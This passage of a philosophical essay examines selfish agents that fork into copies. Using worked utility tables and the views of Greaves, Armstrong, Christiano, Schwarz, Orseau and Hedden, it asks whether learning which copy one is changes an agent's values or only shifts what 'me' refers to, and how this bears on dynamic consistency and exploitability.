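The two standing examples let us date the narrowing more exactly. Suppose a copy has woken up but doesn't yet know which city it is in. If it could divide 100 units between the cities, it would value giving *a* units to one of them at ½√*a* + ½√(100 − *a*). This is half the original's figure for every division, so the copy would still want an equal split. But if it could either have 1 unit itself or send 2 to the other copy, it would take the 1 without needing to know where it was. It prefers itself to the other copy from the moment it wakes, and learns from the bell only which city to favour. The original had no other copy to compare itself with, so it could have had this preference only if it could already wonder which copy it would be.

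### Wondering which copy one will be

Philosophers of physics have discussed this kind of wondering because of the Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible outcome of a measurement happens, each in its own branch of the universe. The experimenter splits too, so she has a successor in each branch who sees that branch's outcome. If she knows all this beforehand, it is hard to say what she could be uncertain about, or what the probabilities in quantum mechanics could be probabilities of.

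Saunders and Wallace (2008), in *Branching and Uncertainty*, argue that a person can be uncertain before a fork about which branch is hers. They propose interpreting ordinary sentences so that an experimenter in a branching world who says "I don't know what I will see" is telling the truth. Their proposal draws on Lewis's view that both people existed before the fork. If so, A and B could each wonder beforehand which one she was, and each could want the chooser to be generous for purely self-interested reasons.

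Critics reply that nothing the experimenter says before the split can refer to one future self rather than the other, because her words belong equally to both. Lewis's remarks support this objection. He held that a shared stage can have only plural wishes, and if that is right, it is hard to see how the stage could wonder "which one am I?" in the singular.

Greaves (2003), in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, argues that the experimenter has nothing to be uncertain about. Greaves assumes that once physics has fixed what happens to every later observer, there is no further fact about which of them the experimenter will be. The experimenter should therefore feel that she knows exactly what will happen, including what will happen to her. She still has to decide what to do, and Greaves argues that people's ordinary reasons for caring about their one future also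 apply to several. The numbers that look like probabilities measure how much the experimenter cares about each branch.

If the original cares equally about both copies, these weights are one half each. It then values a division at ½√*a* + ½√(100 − *a*), as it would if it had a one-half chance of being either copy, so we can't tell the two accounts apart by asking which division it wants. They differ about what happens after the fork. On the uncertainty account, B's share drops out of A's calculation because A has discovered that it isn't B. On Greaves's account, the original already knew everything and gave B's share weight because it cared about B. B's share drops out because A no longer cares about B, and A has made no discovery that explains the change.

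Price (2008), in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, gives a reason to doubt that the uncertainty is needed. Decision theory requires agents to care about outcomes, but not to live through them. A person can bet on whether a child will be happy, and the bet shows how much the person cares about the child's happiness. Price imagines short-lived creatures who make every decision as if on their deathbed. They could still plan well for a future that none of them expected to see. An original could likewise want its copies to share without expecting to be either of them, as a parent might want two children to share.

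Price also points out that an agent who expects every outcome to happen has something new to care about. For example, an original might dislike one copy doing better than the other. An ordinary gambler can't have a preference like this about the outcomes of a single bet, because only one will occur. This makes it less plausible that concern for two real successors is just uncertainty about a single successor.

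A copy that has woken but hasn't looked around can wonder which one it is, at least after a symmetrical fork. Schwarz (2025) argues in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief* that other kinds of copying needn't produce this doubt. Suppose you spend a week building a duplicate of your own brain in a vat. When you switch it on, it has the same experiences and apparent memories as you, and many philosophers would conclude that you should now be unsure which of the two you are. Schwarz thinks you should remain confident that you are the ordinary person, because you knew on Monday what you would learn by Friday and didn't regard any of it as evidence against this belief.

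Becoming unsure could also cost you money. In a version where the machine duplicates your whole body, you pay 90 cents on Monday for a ticket that pays $1 if you once went to school. By Saturday you suspect that you are the new duplicate, who never did, so you sell the ticket back for 60 cents. Schwarz notes that the argument only works if the duplicate doesn't count as you. But then a selfish agent doesn't have a 50% chance of becoming the duplicate, so it has no reason of this kind to share with it. The excuse that a copy has only learned which one it is therefore applies only when both copies have an equal claim to being the original agent.

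### The value of giving and of taking

Suppose A's defender wins this argument, and the original can sensibly give itself a one-half chance of being each copy. Its policies for the gift choice then have these values:

| Policy for the chooser | If I am the chooser | If I am the other copy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the 1 unit | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Give the 2 units | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Giving is the better policy, yielding 1 compared with 0.5 for taking. Once the agent learns that it is the chooser, only the first column of figures matters to it, and taking is better, yielding 1 compared with 0 for giving.

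The division of 100 units works in the same way. Before the agent learns which copy it is, an equal split is worth 7.07, because it will receive 50 units either way. Giving everything to A is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5. Once the agent learns that it is A, the equal split is still worth 7.07, but giving everything to A is now worth 10.

Schwarz's article gives a reason to apply the test for harmless learning to A even if A isn't strictly the original. The reason comes from a gamble with a coin that has a 99% chance of landing heads. There are 100 rooms. On heads, you go into one of them, and a machine divides your friend Pedro into 99 copies to fill the others. On tails, the machine divides you instead of Pedro. You wake up with your own memories and wonder how the coin landed.

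Schwarz argues that the rules for revising beliefs don't depend on the metaphysics of identity. Whenever one state of belief develops out of another, we can ask how it ought to develop. So even if nobody survives division, you should stay 99% confident that the coin landed heads, rather than conclude that it must have because you still exist. If that inference were sound, anyone could refute the Everett interpretation by noticing that she still exists after a measurement. The same question seems to apply to preferences. A's preferences developed out of the original's, so we can ask whether they did so in the right way.

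A passes the test because the original, supposing it would be the chooser, already preferred taking the unit by 1 to 0. But A also breaks the plan the original ranked best, which was to give. In Schwarz's terms, the plan to give is rationally choosable for the original, but a selfish A can't rationally implement it.

The plan specified what to do on learning "I am the chooser", so A can't justify abandoning it by saying that the original made it without that knowledge.

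### Why ordinary learning does not break plans

For an agent that maximises expected utility, passing the test for harmless learning usually guarantees that the plan survives too. Price, following a survey by Greaves, sets out the standard theory of Leonard Savage, which treats an act as a function from states of the world to consequences. In the example, a woman is going for a walk and doesn't know whether it will rain. If she could wait for the weather before deciding about her umbrella, her plan would have two parts, *x* for rain and *y* for dry weather. With a probability *p* of rain,

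Value of the plan = *p* · *u*(*x*, rain) + (1 − *p*) · *u*(*y*, dry)

She can choose *x* and *y* separately, and *x* appears only in the first term, so the best overall plan must also make the first term as large as possible. When it rains, only the first term matters, so she still wants to do what she planned.

For the fork, the calculation is

Value of the policy = ½ · *u*(*x*, I am A) + ½ · *u*(*x*, I am B)

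where *x* is what A does. This time *x* appears in both terms. If A gives instead of taking, the first term falls by 0.5 and the second rises by 1. The best policy for the sum is not the best for the first term alone, so an agent that learns "I am A" and drops the second term will want to do something else.

Rain and dry weather are different ways the world could turn out, and taking an umbrella in one does nothing for the walker in the other. But "I am A" and "I am B" are two centres in the same world, meaning two people I could be in it. A's act happens in that world whichever copy I am, and it determines what both copies receive.

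Nina's chess match is a useful comparison because its numbers matched the fork's. Suppose that whoever plays White decides how to divide the purse. Planning to keep everything when she is White is worth ½ × 10 = 5 to Nina, while planning to share is worth ½ × 7.07 = 3.54. Omar decides what she receives when she is Black. Her best plan is therefore to keep everything, and she will carry it out, though she would have liked a rule that made both players share.

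If Nina forks and her copies play each other, both the copy with White and the copy with Black continue her. "White shares" is then a plan for one of her successors to carry out. She values it at 7.07, against 5 for "White keeps everything", so her plan now fails when the copy with White keeps the purse.

The fork also differs from Raiffa's urn, where people change their minds about a gamble after drawing a white ball because they don't value their prospects separately for each state. A maximiser of expected utility always values them separately, and so does A. A also uses the same utilities as before and revises its probabilities correctly, but the plan still fails because one act fixes the payoffs in two states.

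As a result, information can be harmful. In an ordinary gamble, a maximiser of expected utility can't expect to do worse by looking at free information before choosing. But suppose a machine picks one copy at random and lets it divide the 100 units by name. If that copy doesn't know its name, it will choose an equal split, which is worth 7.07 to the original. If it does know, it will take everything, which is worth only 5 to the original. Christiano makes a similar point about a puzzle in which looking inside a box changes an agent's preferences. The agent could avoid the change by not looking. A can't avoid the information in the gift choice, because the offer itself reveals that A is the chooser.

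Similarity between the copies doesn't give A a selfish reason to give either. *Can you control the past* describes a deterministic AI that wants money only for itself and faces a prisoner's dilemma against a perfect copy. If it expects the copy to choose as it does, it has a selfish reason to cooperate. Two copies that each had to choose whether to give could reason the same way, because if both gave, each would receive 2 instead of 1. But in the standing example B has no choice to make, so A can't gain by being the kind of copy that gives.

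### The coin that the predictor tosses

Counterfactual mugging, the puzzle that led Dai to the gift choice, has the same structure without any copying. Suppose the predictor asks for $100 on tails and, on heads, pays $10,000 to an agent that would have paid. If the predictor never makes a mistake, the two policies have these values:

| Policy when asked | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
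| Pay | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, the agent wants to be an agent that pays. Once the coin has landed tails, paying loses $100 and refusing loses nothing. An agent that refuses passes the test for harmless learning, since it already preferred refusing on the supposition that the coin lands tails. But refusing breaks its best plan, which was to pay, because the predictor bases what the agent receives on heads on what it would do on tails.

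Christiano describes the general pattern in an interview with Robert Wiblin, part of which appears in *Christiano decision theory excerpt*. A person faces a situation where some act is bad for him, although it is good for him in other situations and he would have committed to it in advance. Christiano's everyday example is keeping a secret. Revealing it might do some good now, but the person would never have heard it if others had known that he reveals secrets. What he would do on one occasion affects another through what other people expect of him.

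The mugging and the fork differ in who benefits. If A gives, B enjoys 2 units of pleasure, but if the agent in the mugging pays after tails, nobody gains the $10,000, because the coin didn't land heads. Kindness therefore solves the fork more easily than the mugging. Christiano considers an altruist who would use any money to improve the world. This altruist would pay $1 so that his copy in the other city could have $2, even after hearing the bell. When there is only one city and the bell might not have rung, it is less clear whether an altruist should still care about people in the silent world, which turned out not to be real. Christiano thinks that rational minds could differ on this.

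### Telling a selfish copy its room number

So far the calculation has treated A's discovery purely as information. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, gives a reason to doubt that it is only information. He compares selfish copies to two nationalists from different countries who both believe in "my country right or wrong". The nationalists want different things even though they phrase their preference identically.

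Under Armstrong's principle of consistency over time, an agent can commit itself to a future decision unless its future copy has forgotten the commitment or has different preferences. A note adds that the principle doesn't cover identical selfish copies, because their preferences differ even when they are the same agent at different moments. A's refusal to give therefore doesn't violate the principle, because A's preferences differ from the original's. But anyone who excuses the refusal by saying that A has only learned which copy it is denies that difference.

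Armstrong defended a similar claim when Dai asked him about a variant of the Sleeping Beauty problem. A machine tosses a fair coin and creates one woman, in Room 1, on heads, or two identical women, in Rooms 1 and 2, on tails. A selfish Beauty learns that she is in Room 1 and must decide how much to pay for a ticket that pays $1 on heads. Armstrong answered that telling her the room number changes her utility as well as her information.

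Suppose the ticket costs 60 cents. Before Beauty knows her room, she considers the policy of buying if she is in Room 1. On heads she gains 40 cents. On tails she has a one-half chance of being the woman in Room 1, so she loses 30 cents on average. The policy is worth ½ × 40 − ½ × 30 = 5 cents. Once she knows that she is in Room 1, Armstrong counts the whole 60-cent loss on tails as hers, so buying is worth ½ × 40 − ½ × 60 = −10 cents. Learning her room lowers the most she would agree to pay from 67 cents to 50.

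If the room number were only information, she would not change her mind. She would also revise her opinion of the coin, because a woman who might have been in Room 2 on tails should become more confident of heads when she finds herself in Room 1:

| | Heads, Room 1 | Tails, Room 1 | Tails, Room 2 | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before she knows her room | ½ | ¼ | ¼ | 67 cents |
| Afterwards, if the number is only information | ⅔ | ⅓ | 0 | 67 cents |
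| Afterwards, on Armstrong's calculation | ½ | ½ | 0 | 50 cents |

The first two rows give the same price because each woman's ticket purchase affects only herself. Learning which woman she is therefore can't make Beauty abandon the plan, just as learning couldn't for the walker with the umbrella. Only a change in how much she cares about the woman in Room 1 can do that. In the gift choice, where A's act also affects B, the plan fails on either account.

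Dai objected to calculations like the one in the last row. Suppose someone tosses a coin in front of 100 strangers who can't see it, tells 99 of them how it landed and tells the other one the opposite. You hear "heads". You should presumably pay up to 99 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on heads. But suppose a selfish agent averages, in each world, over only the people it could still be, which means those who heard "heads". It then gives the two worlds equal weight and will pay no more than 50 cents, despite the strong evidence for heads. Armstrong replied that averaging over all 100 people gives the right answer, but Dai doubted that a selfish agent would care about those who had heard "tails". The example suggests that we should let facts about one's own situation change one's beliefs before we conclude that they have changed one's values.

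Even if we treat the room number as information, we still need to know who "I" could have been. Armstrong's paper distinguishes two kinds of selfishness using two possible women, Sleeping Beauty and Snow White. If a coin lands heads, a machine creates only one of them, each with equal probability. If it lands tails, the machine creates both. Every woman can buy a coupon that pays £1 on tails, and they all decide alike. A physically selfish Sleeping Beauty cares only about the woman with her body, so she ignores the case where Snow White exists alone and pays up to 67 pence. A psychologically selfish Sleeping Beauty counts whoever exists on heads as herself, because that woman would have the same mind, so she pays no more than 50 pence. Both have the same evidence and want the most for "me". Armstrong concludes in a note that selfishness is not a stable concept, because agents that can change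 their definition of it will be motivated to do so.

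## Whether changed values and a shifted referent lead to different choices

Armstrong thinks that a selfish agent's preferences change when it learns which copy it is, while others think that it only gains information. Both sides can agree about what the agent does next, and Paul Christiano doubts that they have anything else to disagree about. He thinks that saying his preferences change when a machine copies him is equivalent to saying that they stay fixed but refer to something like "the real me", whose meaning changes.

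At any moment a copy occupies one centre c, and the function u(w, c) then gives one ranking of worlds. The changed-values description lists these rankings, one for each copy at each moment, while the shifted-referent description gives the function that generates the list. Each description can be derived from the other, so both imply the same choice from every copy at every moment.

However, the argument covers only the situations on the list. We usually expect a description of someone's values to predict what they would do in other situations too, for example if they lost their memory or believed a lie. Two descriptions can agree on every listed situation and still differ on others. To find out whether these two differ, we need to know what produces A's rankings.

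### Three selfish agents

In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Dai listed three ways to build a selfish agent. A perception-based agent computes utility from its own perceptions. A description-based agent has a fixed utility function that covers the whole world and includes a detailed description of the agent. A narrowing agent starts out caring about everyone, and after each observation it stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation.

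Peter de Blanc's *The Domain of Your Utility Function* distinguishes utility functions that depend only on perceptions, such as pleasure minus pain, from those that don't, such as the number of living humans. A commenter illustrated the difference with a choice between two pills when your best friend is dying. One pill will cure him but leave you convinced for life that he died. The other will let him die but leave you convinced that he recovered, and you will hallucinate pleasant conversations with him. Most people would choose the cure, but a perception-based agent that wanted pleasure would choose the hallucinations.

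Some people argue that every agent must be perception-based, because the outside world can affect an agent's decisions only through its mind. De Blanc replies that the inputs to an agent's calculation must be in its mind now, but they can be predictions about a friend or a forest rather than about its own future mind. So nothing in decision theory prevents A from caring about B, and A is selfish because of how it was designed.

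The perception-based agent uses the same function before and after the fork. Before the fork, it adds up the pleasure in both streams of experience that will continue its own. Afterwards, A counts only one stream, so A rejects the original's choice in both examples, as it does under the selfish function u(w, c).

The description-based agent never changes its mind. If the description fits both copies, the original and both copies want an equal split, and A gives B the 2 units. If the description fits only A, as it did for Paul, all three, including B, want A to have everything. A description of the agent's structure alone will fit both copies when they wake. *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (2015) points out the general difficulty that, if utility depends on the whole history of the world, an agent can't have preferences about itself without also having preferences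 about all identical structures.

An agent whose description of itself fits both copies can still be selfish towards everyone else. Armstrong describes a Sleeping Beauty who would rather eat a chocolate bar than let Cinderella have it, but doesn't mind whether she or another Sleeping Beauty eats it. Her copies agree with her whether they state their preferences with pronouns or with names.

The narrowing agent's values do change. Both copies have made all the original's observations, so the original cares about both. When A reads the label on its door, it replaces a function that counts both copies with one that counts only A. In the gift choice, the offer alone is enough to cause this change, because only the chooser receives the offer.

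| Agent | Original wants A to | A decides to | Original's best division (A / B) | A's best division | B's best division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception-based | Give | Take | 50 / 50 | 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 |
| Description-based, fits both copies | Give | Give | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 |
| Description-based, fits only A | Take | Take | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| Narrowing | Give | Take | 50 / 50 | 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 |

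The perception-based and narrowing agents make the same choices in both examples, although one keeps its function and the other replaces it. This supports Christiano, since nobody could tell the agents apart by watching these choices.

But the two agents can choose differently if someone asks them before the copies' experiences diverge. Suppose both copies have just woken and have seen nothing that distinguishes them. A machine asks each whether it would rather receive 1 unit or send 2 to the other copy, then acts on one of the answers at random. The narrowing agent still cares equally about both copies, so it sends the 2 units. The perception-based agent already cares only about its own stream, so it takes the 1 unit, unless it expects the other copy to answer as it does.

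### A robot with a register

Adding up the two streams was an assumption. An example from the comments on *the iless eye*, a LessWrong post about what someone should expect to experience after being copied, shows why the agent needs some such assumption. A robot stores a number H in a register and chooses whatever maximises the expected value of H, which rises or falls depending on conditions in the world. If a machine copies the robot, it copies the register too, so "the value of H" becomes ambiguous.

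The commenter was responding to a case Dai had raised in the same discussion. Copy A has a button. If A presses it, A will be tortured, and if A doesn't, copy B will be tortured for longer. This is like the gift choice, with pain instead of pleasure. Before the copying, a person would want A to press the button. Dai thought an ideally rational A would press it, but expected that a human copy probably wouldn't.

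What the robot does depends on how the programmer defines "the value of H". If it means the value held by the present copy, A won't press the button, and before the fork the robot has no well-defined quantity to maximise. The programmer could instead tell the robot to add up or average H over every copy descended from the state that is making the decision. As the commenter thought, this robot would want A to press the button both before and after the fork, but only if A keeps counting the descendants of the original's state. If A counts the descendants of its own current state, B isn't among them, and A leaves the button alone. The selfish function from the earlier sections works the same way.

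The programmer must also choose whether the robot maximises the sum or the average of H over its copies. The choice makes no difference when the number of copies is fixed, but it affects whether the robot wants to be copied. Suppose H will be 10 if the robot stays single and 6 in each of two copies if it forks. Forking gives a sum of 12 and an average of 6, so a robot that maximises the sum wants to fork and one that maximises the average doesn't. Neither the laws of probability nor the instruction "maximise my register" determines which robot to build, so the original's preference for "the most for me" is incomplete until someone specifies how to count two successors.

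Another commenter under *the iless eye* argued that thought experiments about copying minds effectively change the agent's values, because people express many of their preferences in terms of "future experience", and this stops working when the phrase has no unique experience to refer to. The commenter moves from a problem about reference to a conclusion about values, which is an easy step if the two descriptions are equivalent.

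Orseau's talk *The Multi-Slot Framework* (2014) is about artificial agents that move or copy themselves between robot bodies. It defines a copy-centred agent that values the futures of all its direct copies equally. Orseau interprets this agent in two ways: it may care about all its copies, or it may predict that it will become one of them without knowing which. Both interpretations use the same formula, so they can't lead to different choices.

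Choices do change if the agent defines its future differently. Suppose a robot can stay in its body for a reward of R′ at each step, or copy itself into another body for a reward of R. If it copies itself, the robot left behind receives nothing and the environment then deletes it. An agent that identifies with its body always stays. The copy-centred agent copies itself only if

R > R′ · (2 − γ) / (1 − γ)

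where γ is the weight it gives to each step relative to the one before. It demands a high price because half of its concern goes to a copy with no reward and no future. If γ is 0.9, R must be more than 11 times R′. Both agents want the most reward for "me", but they disagree about who that is.

In the companion paper, Orseau's *Teleporting Universal Intelligent Agents*, the agent's decision also depends on what it believes its future will be, and that belief depends on how its value function is defined. Orseau's framework doesn't let copies interact, so it can't represent A's choice to give or take. But it separates the practical question of which copies count from the verbal question of whether the agent cares about its copies or expects to become one.

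### Making the copies forget

A test that distinguishes changed values from a shifted referent must separate A's beliefs about who it is from the fork's other effects on A. The following test does not come from any of these writers.

Suppose A and B read their labels, so each wants all 100 units. A machine then erases their memories of everything since the fork, changes nothing else in their heads, and puts them in identical rooms. Each copy writes down how many units should go to A and how many to B, and the machine picks one of the two answers at random and carries it out.

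If A always wanted the most for "me", it will go back to preferring an equal split, because it again doesn't know whether it is A or B. The same is true of B. But if the fork gave A a lasting concern for A alone, A will write 100 / 0 even without knowing that it is A, just as a man with amnesia may forget where he grew up but still want a particular football team to win.

If the copies are asked to divide the units between "me" and "the other copy", the predictions reverse. A copy that wants the most for "me" will keep everything, because it can do that without knowing its label. A copy that wants the most for A will prefer an equal split, because if it gives everything to "me", A has only a one-half chance of getting it.

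| What copy A wants after forgetting | Asked to divide between "A" and "B" | Asked to divide between "me" and "the other copy" |
|---|---|---|
| The most for me | 50 / 50 | Everything to me |
| The most for A | 100 / 0 | An equal split |

The machine can also give A partial evidence about its label. If A believes with probability *p* that it is A and wants the most for "me", it will choose the *a* that maximises

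*p* · √*a* + (1 − *p*) · √(100 − *a*)

The best choice is *a* = 100*p*² / (*p*² + (1 − *p*)²). At 70% confidence, A will assign itself about 84 units, and at 90% about 99. If the machine lies and convinces A that it is B, A will give everything to B. If A had a lasting concern for A, it would give A all 100 units in every case.

### Whether forgetting undoes the change

Someone who thinks that A's values changed may object that the machine erased the change along with the memories. Perhaps A's concern for A alone consisted of its memory of being A. If so, a copy that goes back to sharing has changed its values twice, and we can't learn anything from its answer.

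Armstrong imagines a potion that makes Sleeping Beauty forget her life before Monday but leaves her preferences intact. Stipulating this in a thought experiment doesn't show that a copy's preferences would survive the loss of its memories. For the narrowing agent, that depends on its program. If the agent overwrote its old utility function when it read the label, the new one will remain after the memory is erased. If it recomputes its utility function each time from a record of its observations, erasing the record will restore its concern for both copies.

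The test is therefore stronger in one direction than in the other. If A keeps writing 100 / 0 after it forgets, its preference can't simply be "the most for me". If A goes back to sharing, someone can still say that its values changed, but those values would have to follow A's beliefs very closely. They would have to favour A by about 84 units to 16 at 70% confidence, and switch to favouring B as soon as A believed a lie. Ordinary changes of taste don't depend so closely on beliefs. A woman who came to love opera over many evenings could forget them all and still love it.

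Someone who thinks A's values changed could accept that those values follow A's beliefs in this way. The two descriptions would then predict the same choices in every version of the test and differ only in wording.

Nobody has forked a person, so we can only guess how a human copy would respond. Christiano's copies care equally about both cities until they hear the bell, which suggests that they would care equally again if they forgot hearing it. A copy that had spent twenty years as A might respond differently, because it could have formed attachments to people and projects in A's life that would remain even if it forgot it was A. Its answer might reflect both a shifted referent and some change in values.

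A return to sharing would not rule out dynamic inconsistency in A, because the present-biased agent would also return to his earlier preference. Suppose he is about to take 100 on day 30, and someone convinces him that it is day 0. He will again prefer to wait for the 110. He is still a standard example of dynamic inconsistency, even though his values never changed.

### Freezing values or rewinding them

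The two descriptions might also lead to different advice about what A should do with its values. In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Dai contrasts two policies. A narrowing AI would judge its own design by its current values and conclude that it could serve them best by becoming a description-based agent with a fixed copy of them. Dai thinks people judge themselves differently, by something mysterious that we call "normativity" or "philosophy". A person might decide that it was a mistake to let observations change their values, and restore the earlier ones.

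Dai also mentions the possibility of keeping an "irrational" way of deciding because one values having a decision theory that isn't too alien. Copy A will keep all 100 units if it freezes its values after reading its label, but it will give half to B if it rewinds them to before the fork.

The argument for freezing assumes that an agent judges the future by its current utility function. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) also considers agents that judge the future by the utility functions they will have then, and calls them hedonistic. A hedonistic agent has no reason to protect its current values. It could do just as well by acquiring values that anything would satisfy.

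If we say that A's values have changed, rewinding sounds natural, because A seems to have lost something it could recover. If we say that only the referent of "me" has shifted, A still has its old preference, and rewinding would give it a new concern for someone else. The proposed alteration to A is the same under both descriptions, so calling it a restoration gives a selfish A no additional reason to accept it.

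How far an agent can rewind depends on its design, whatever we call the change. A narrowing agent began by caring about everyone, so rewinding it to before its first observation would undo its selfishness. Suppose that a stranger, C, could also receive some of the 100 units and valued them as the copies do. The fully rewound agent would want to split the units equally among all three, for a total value of 17.32, compared with 14.14 if only A and B shared them. Anyone who wants to undo the narrowing at the fork therefore needs a reason not to undo the earlier narrowing that made the original selfish. A perception-based agent doesn't raise this problem because it never cared about C, so taking its referent back to before the fork would restore concern for both copies but not for strangers.

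The instruction "keep your values as they are" is ambiguous. Suppose A obeys it and later forks into A1 and A2, which have 100 units to divide. If A kept the first-person preference "the most for me", A1 will want everything. If A instead kept a ranking of outcomes that refers to A by a description fitting both successors, A1 and A2 will share equally. Both policies lead to the same choices until A forks, so an engineer who treated them as equivalent could build the wrong agent.

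One commenter under *Where do selfish values come from?* suggested that a narrowing agent could treat "selfishness" as a goal that it doesn't fully know yet. The agent would then learn more about whom the goal concerns from each observation, and its values would never change. The commenter argued that this agent would not want to freeze its values, because freezing would leave it stuck with its current best guess.

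This is correct if each copy's choices affect only that copy. In the gift choice, though, an original that might turn out to be either copy does better on average if the chooser gives, so it would rather freeze its concern for both copies, even though it believes it only learns more about a fixed goal from its observations. An original that expects its values to change has the same reason to freeze them, so the two descriptions lead to the same choice here.

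### What remains a matter of words

Christiano is right about an agent whose behaviour we fully understand. Suppose we know that A keeps everything when it knows its label, shares when it forgets, and assigns itself 84 units when it is 70% sure of its label. We can describe this as either one preference with a shifting referent or a set of values that depend on what A believes about itself, and no further experiment on A would show that either description was wrong.

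Before we know these things, the two descriptions can suggest different answers to questions that aren't just about wording. If A's values changed as a convert's do, A will favour the copy labelled "A" even when it has forgotten that the label is its own. If only the referent of "me" shifted, A won't favour that copy once it has forgotten. The difference also matters when A decides what to preserve in itself, because "the most for me" and "the most for A" are different instructions, even though they lead to the same division today.

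## What wanting to bind one's copies shows

A will keep everything whether it wants "the most for me" or "the most for A", and the original would give something up to prevent this. Some writers conclude that selfish agents are defective, because an agent without defects would not need to bind itself, and the original wants to bind A.

The fault could be any of three things. The agent might be *inconsistent*, meaning that its later choices defeat the plan it earlier ranked best. It might be *exploitable*, meaning that a trader who knows no more than the agent can lead it to an outcome that it always ranks below one it could have had. Or it might be *irrational*, meaning that it violates some requirement of reason. An agent can have one of these faults without another. For example, the man who gave up the monastery when he lost his faith defeated his earlier plan, but few people would call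 him irrational.

### The price of an equal split

Suppose A will receive all 100 units unless the original buys an irrevocable equal split before the fork. If the split costs *p* units, each copy gets half of what is left, so

Value of buying = 2 · √((100 − *p*) / 2)

Leaving everything to A is worth 10 to the original. Buying is also worth 10 when *p* is 50, because two shares of 25 are worth 5 each. The original would therefore give up any amount under 50 units. In the gift choice, it would give up any amount under 1 of the 2 units to ensure that the chooser gives.

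The original would give up as much as half of everything to bind its copies, but that figure depends on how quickly extra units lose their value. If each copy valued its share at the cube root of its size, the original would give up as many as 75 units, and if each valued its share at its size, the original would give up nothing. A keeps everything in all these cases, so a larger amount means that the original more strongly wants the copies to share, not that A has strayed further from the original's wishes.

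If the original had imposed the split for free, A would also give up anything under 50 units to escape it, because A would still end up with more than 50. So A and the original would each give up to the same number of units to overrule the other, and that number doesn't show which of them is at fault, if either is.

The parent with an estate to leave would also pay up to 50 units for a will that the elder child couldn't break. As with the lock on the medicine cabinet, willingness to pay is a sign of inconsistency only if the later chooser is the same agent. A commenter on Christiano's 2022 essay made a similar point about locking in the values of one's future selves. He wrote that this seems fine if we view them all as a single agent, but that if they are distinct agents, it looks a lot like brainwashing someone to agree with us.

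### Trades that leave A with less

On a stronger version of the argument, a trader can exploit the conflict. Suppose again that A gets everything by default. Before the fork, the trader offers the original an equal split for 1 unit. After the fork, the trader offers to cancel the split for another unit. Both fees come out of the units the copies would otherwise receive.

| Stage | Units to A / units to B | Value to the original | Value to A |
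|---|---|---|---|
| No trades | 100 / 0 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| The original has paid 1 | 49.5 / 49.5 | 14.07 | 7.04 |
| A has also paid 1 | 98 / 0 | 9.90 | 9.90 |

Each trade looks good to the agent making it, but together the trades leave A with 98 units instead of the 100 it would have had without them. B gets nothing either way. The original and A both rank this result below making no trades.

A greedier trader could take much more. The original would pay 49 units for the split, since two shares of 25.5 are worth slightly more than 10. A would then pay another 25 to cancel it, since 26 units are better than 25.5. This leaves A with about a quarter of what it would have had. The trader must stop there because A's preference is now settled. Someone with circular preferences about ice cream could lose more, since the trader can start again after every round.

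These trades only work on a naive original. A sophisticated one foresees that A will cancel the split, so it compares the final 98 / 0 with the default and declines. It would still pay up to 50 units for a split that A couldn't cancel. If the trader sold other divisions for 1 unit, the original could buy 98.5 / 0.5, which is worth 10.63 to it. A wouldn't cancel this division, because doing so would leave A with only 98. The sophisticated original still does much worse than it would with the equal split it wanted, but the trader can't make it worse off than if they had never met.

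Anthony DiGiovanni, who has written a sceptical essay on consistency over time, also points out that an agent can refuse a trade that looks good now because it predicts what its later self will do. The agent doesn't need to share its later self's preferences to do this, because it can treat them as a fact about the world, as it would another person's.

### When foresight is not enough

Foresight protects the original in that example because A can cancel the split only if the original has bought it. Without that protection, suppose A is due to receive 70 units and B 30. Before the fork, the original can have a machine move 10 units from A to B. After the fork, A can have the machine move 10 units from B to A, whatever the original did. Each move costs 1 unit, taken from A's share.

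| Who pays for a move | Units to A / units to B | Value to the original | Value to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 70 / 30 | 13.84 | 8.37 |
| Only the original | 59 / 40 | 14.01 | 7.68 |
| Only A | 79 / 20 | 13.36 | 8.89 |
| Both | 68 / 30 | 13.72 | 8.25 |

The original does better by paying, whether or not A pays, and the same is true of A. If both pay, the effects cancel out, and both would prefer that neither had paid. The original and A are in a prisoner's dilemma, like the Monday and Wednesday selves of Dougherty's patient, so the original can foresee everything and still have good reason to pay.

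In *Options and Diachronic Tragedy*, the philosopher Brian Hedden (2013) calls a series of acts like this a tragic sequence, because at every moment the agent would prefer some other series it could have carried out. One of his examples adapts Parfit's story of a young Russian nobleman who is a fervent leftist but knows he will be an equally fervent rightist by middle age. He will inherit $100,000 at 60. He can sign a contract now that will give half of it to left-wing causes, and at 60 he can give the other half to right-wing causes. At each age he prefers to make the donation open to him, but at both ages he would rather keep the money than make two donations that cancel out.

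The same thing happens between strangers. Suppose one neighbour pays $100 to move a fence a metre to the east, and the other pays $100 to move it back. The fence ends up where it started, each neighbour is $100 poorer, and the contractor has been paid $200. Both neighbours would have preferred to leave the fence alone. But neither was inconsistent, and each may have acted rationally if they had no way to reach an agreement.

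The comparison is imperfect because each neighbour loses only his own money, while the original cares about A, and A bears both fees. Hedden responds to this difference in *Time-Slice Rationality*, arguing that if people ought to care about their future selves, their preferences should already reflect this, and we don't need an extra rule against getting into prisoner's dilemmas with oneself. The table already includes the original's concern for A, and the original still pays because it also cares about B.

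The gift choice has no outcome that both the original and A would prefer to the actual one. When A keeps the 1 unit, the original's wish fails but A gets what it wants. A trader needs something they both care about, which in the fence-like case is how much A receives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on dynamic choice draws a related distinction between agents too fragmented to have any ongoing concerns, who may inevitably choose inconsistently over time, and agents who keep such concerns but serve them badly, among whom it finds the puzzling cases. A selfish agent that forks belongs partly to each group, because its concern for A continues throughout, while its concern for B stops at the fork in one of the two lines of descent.

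### Whether reason makes demands over time

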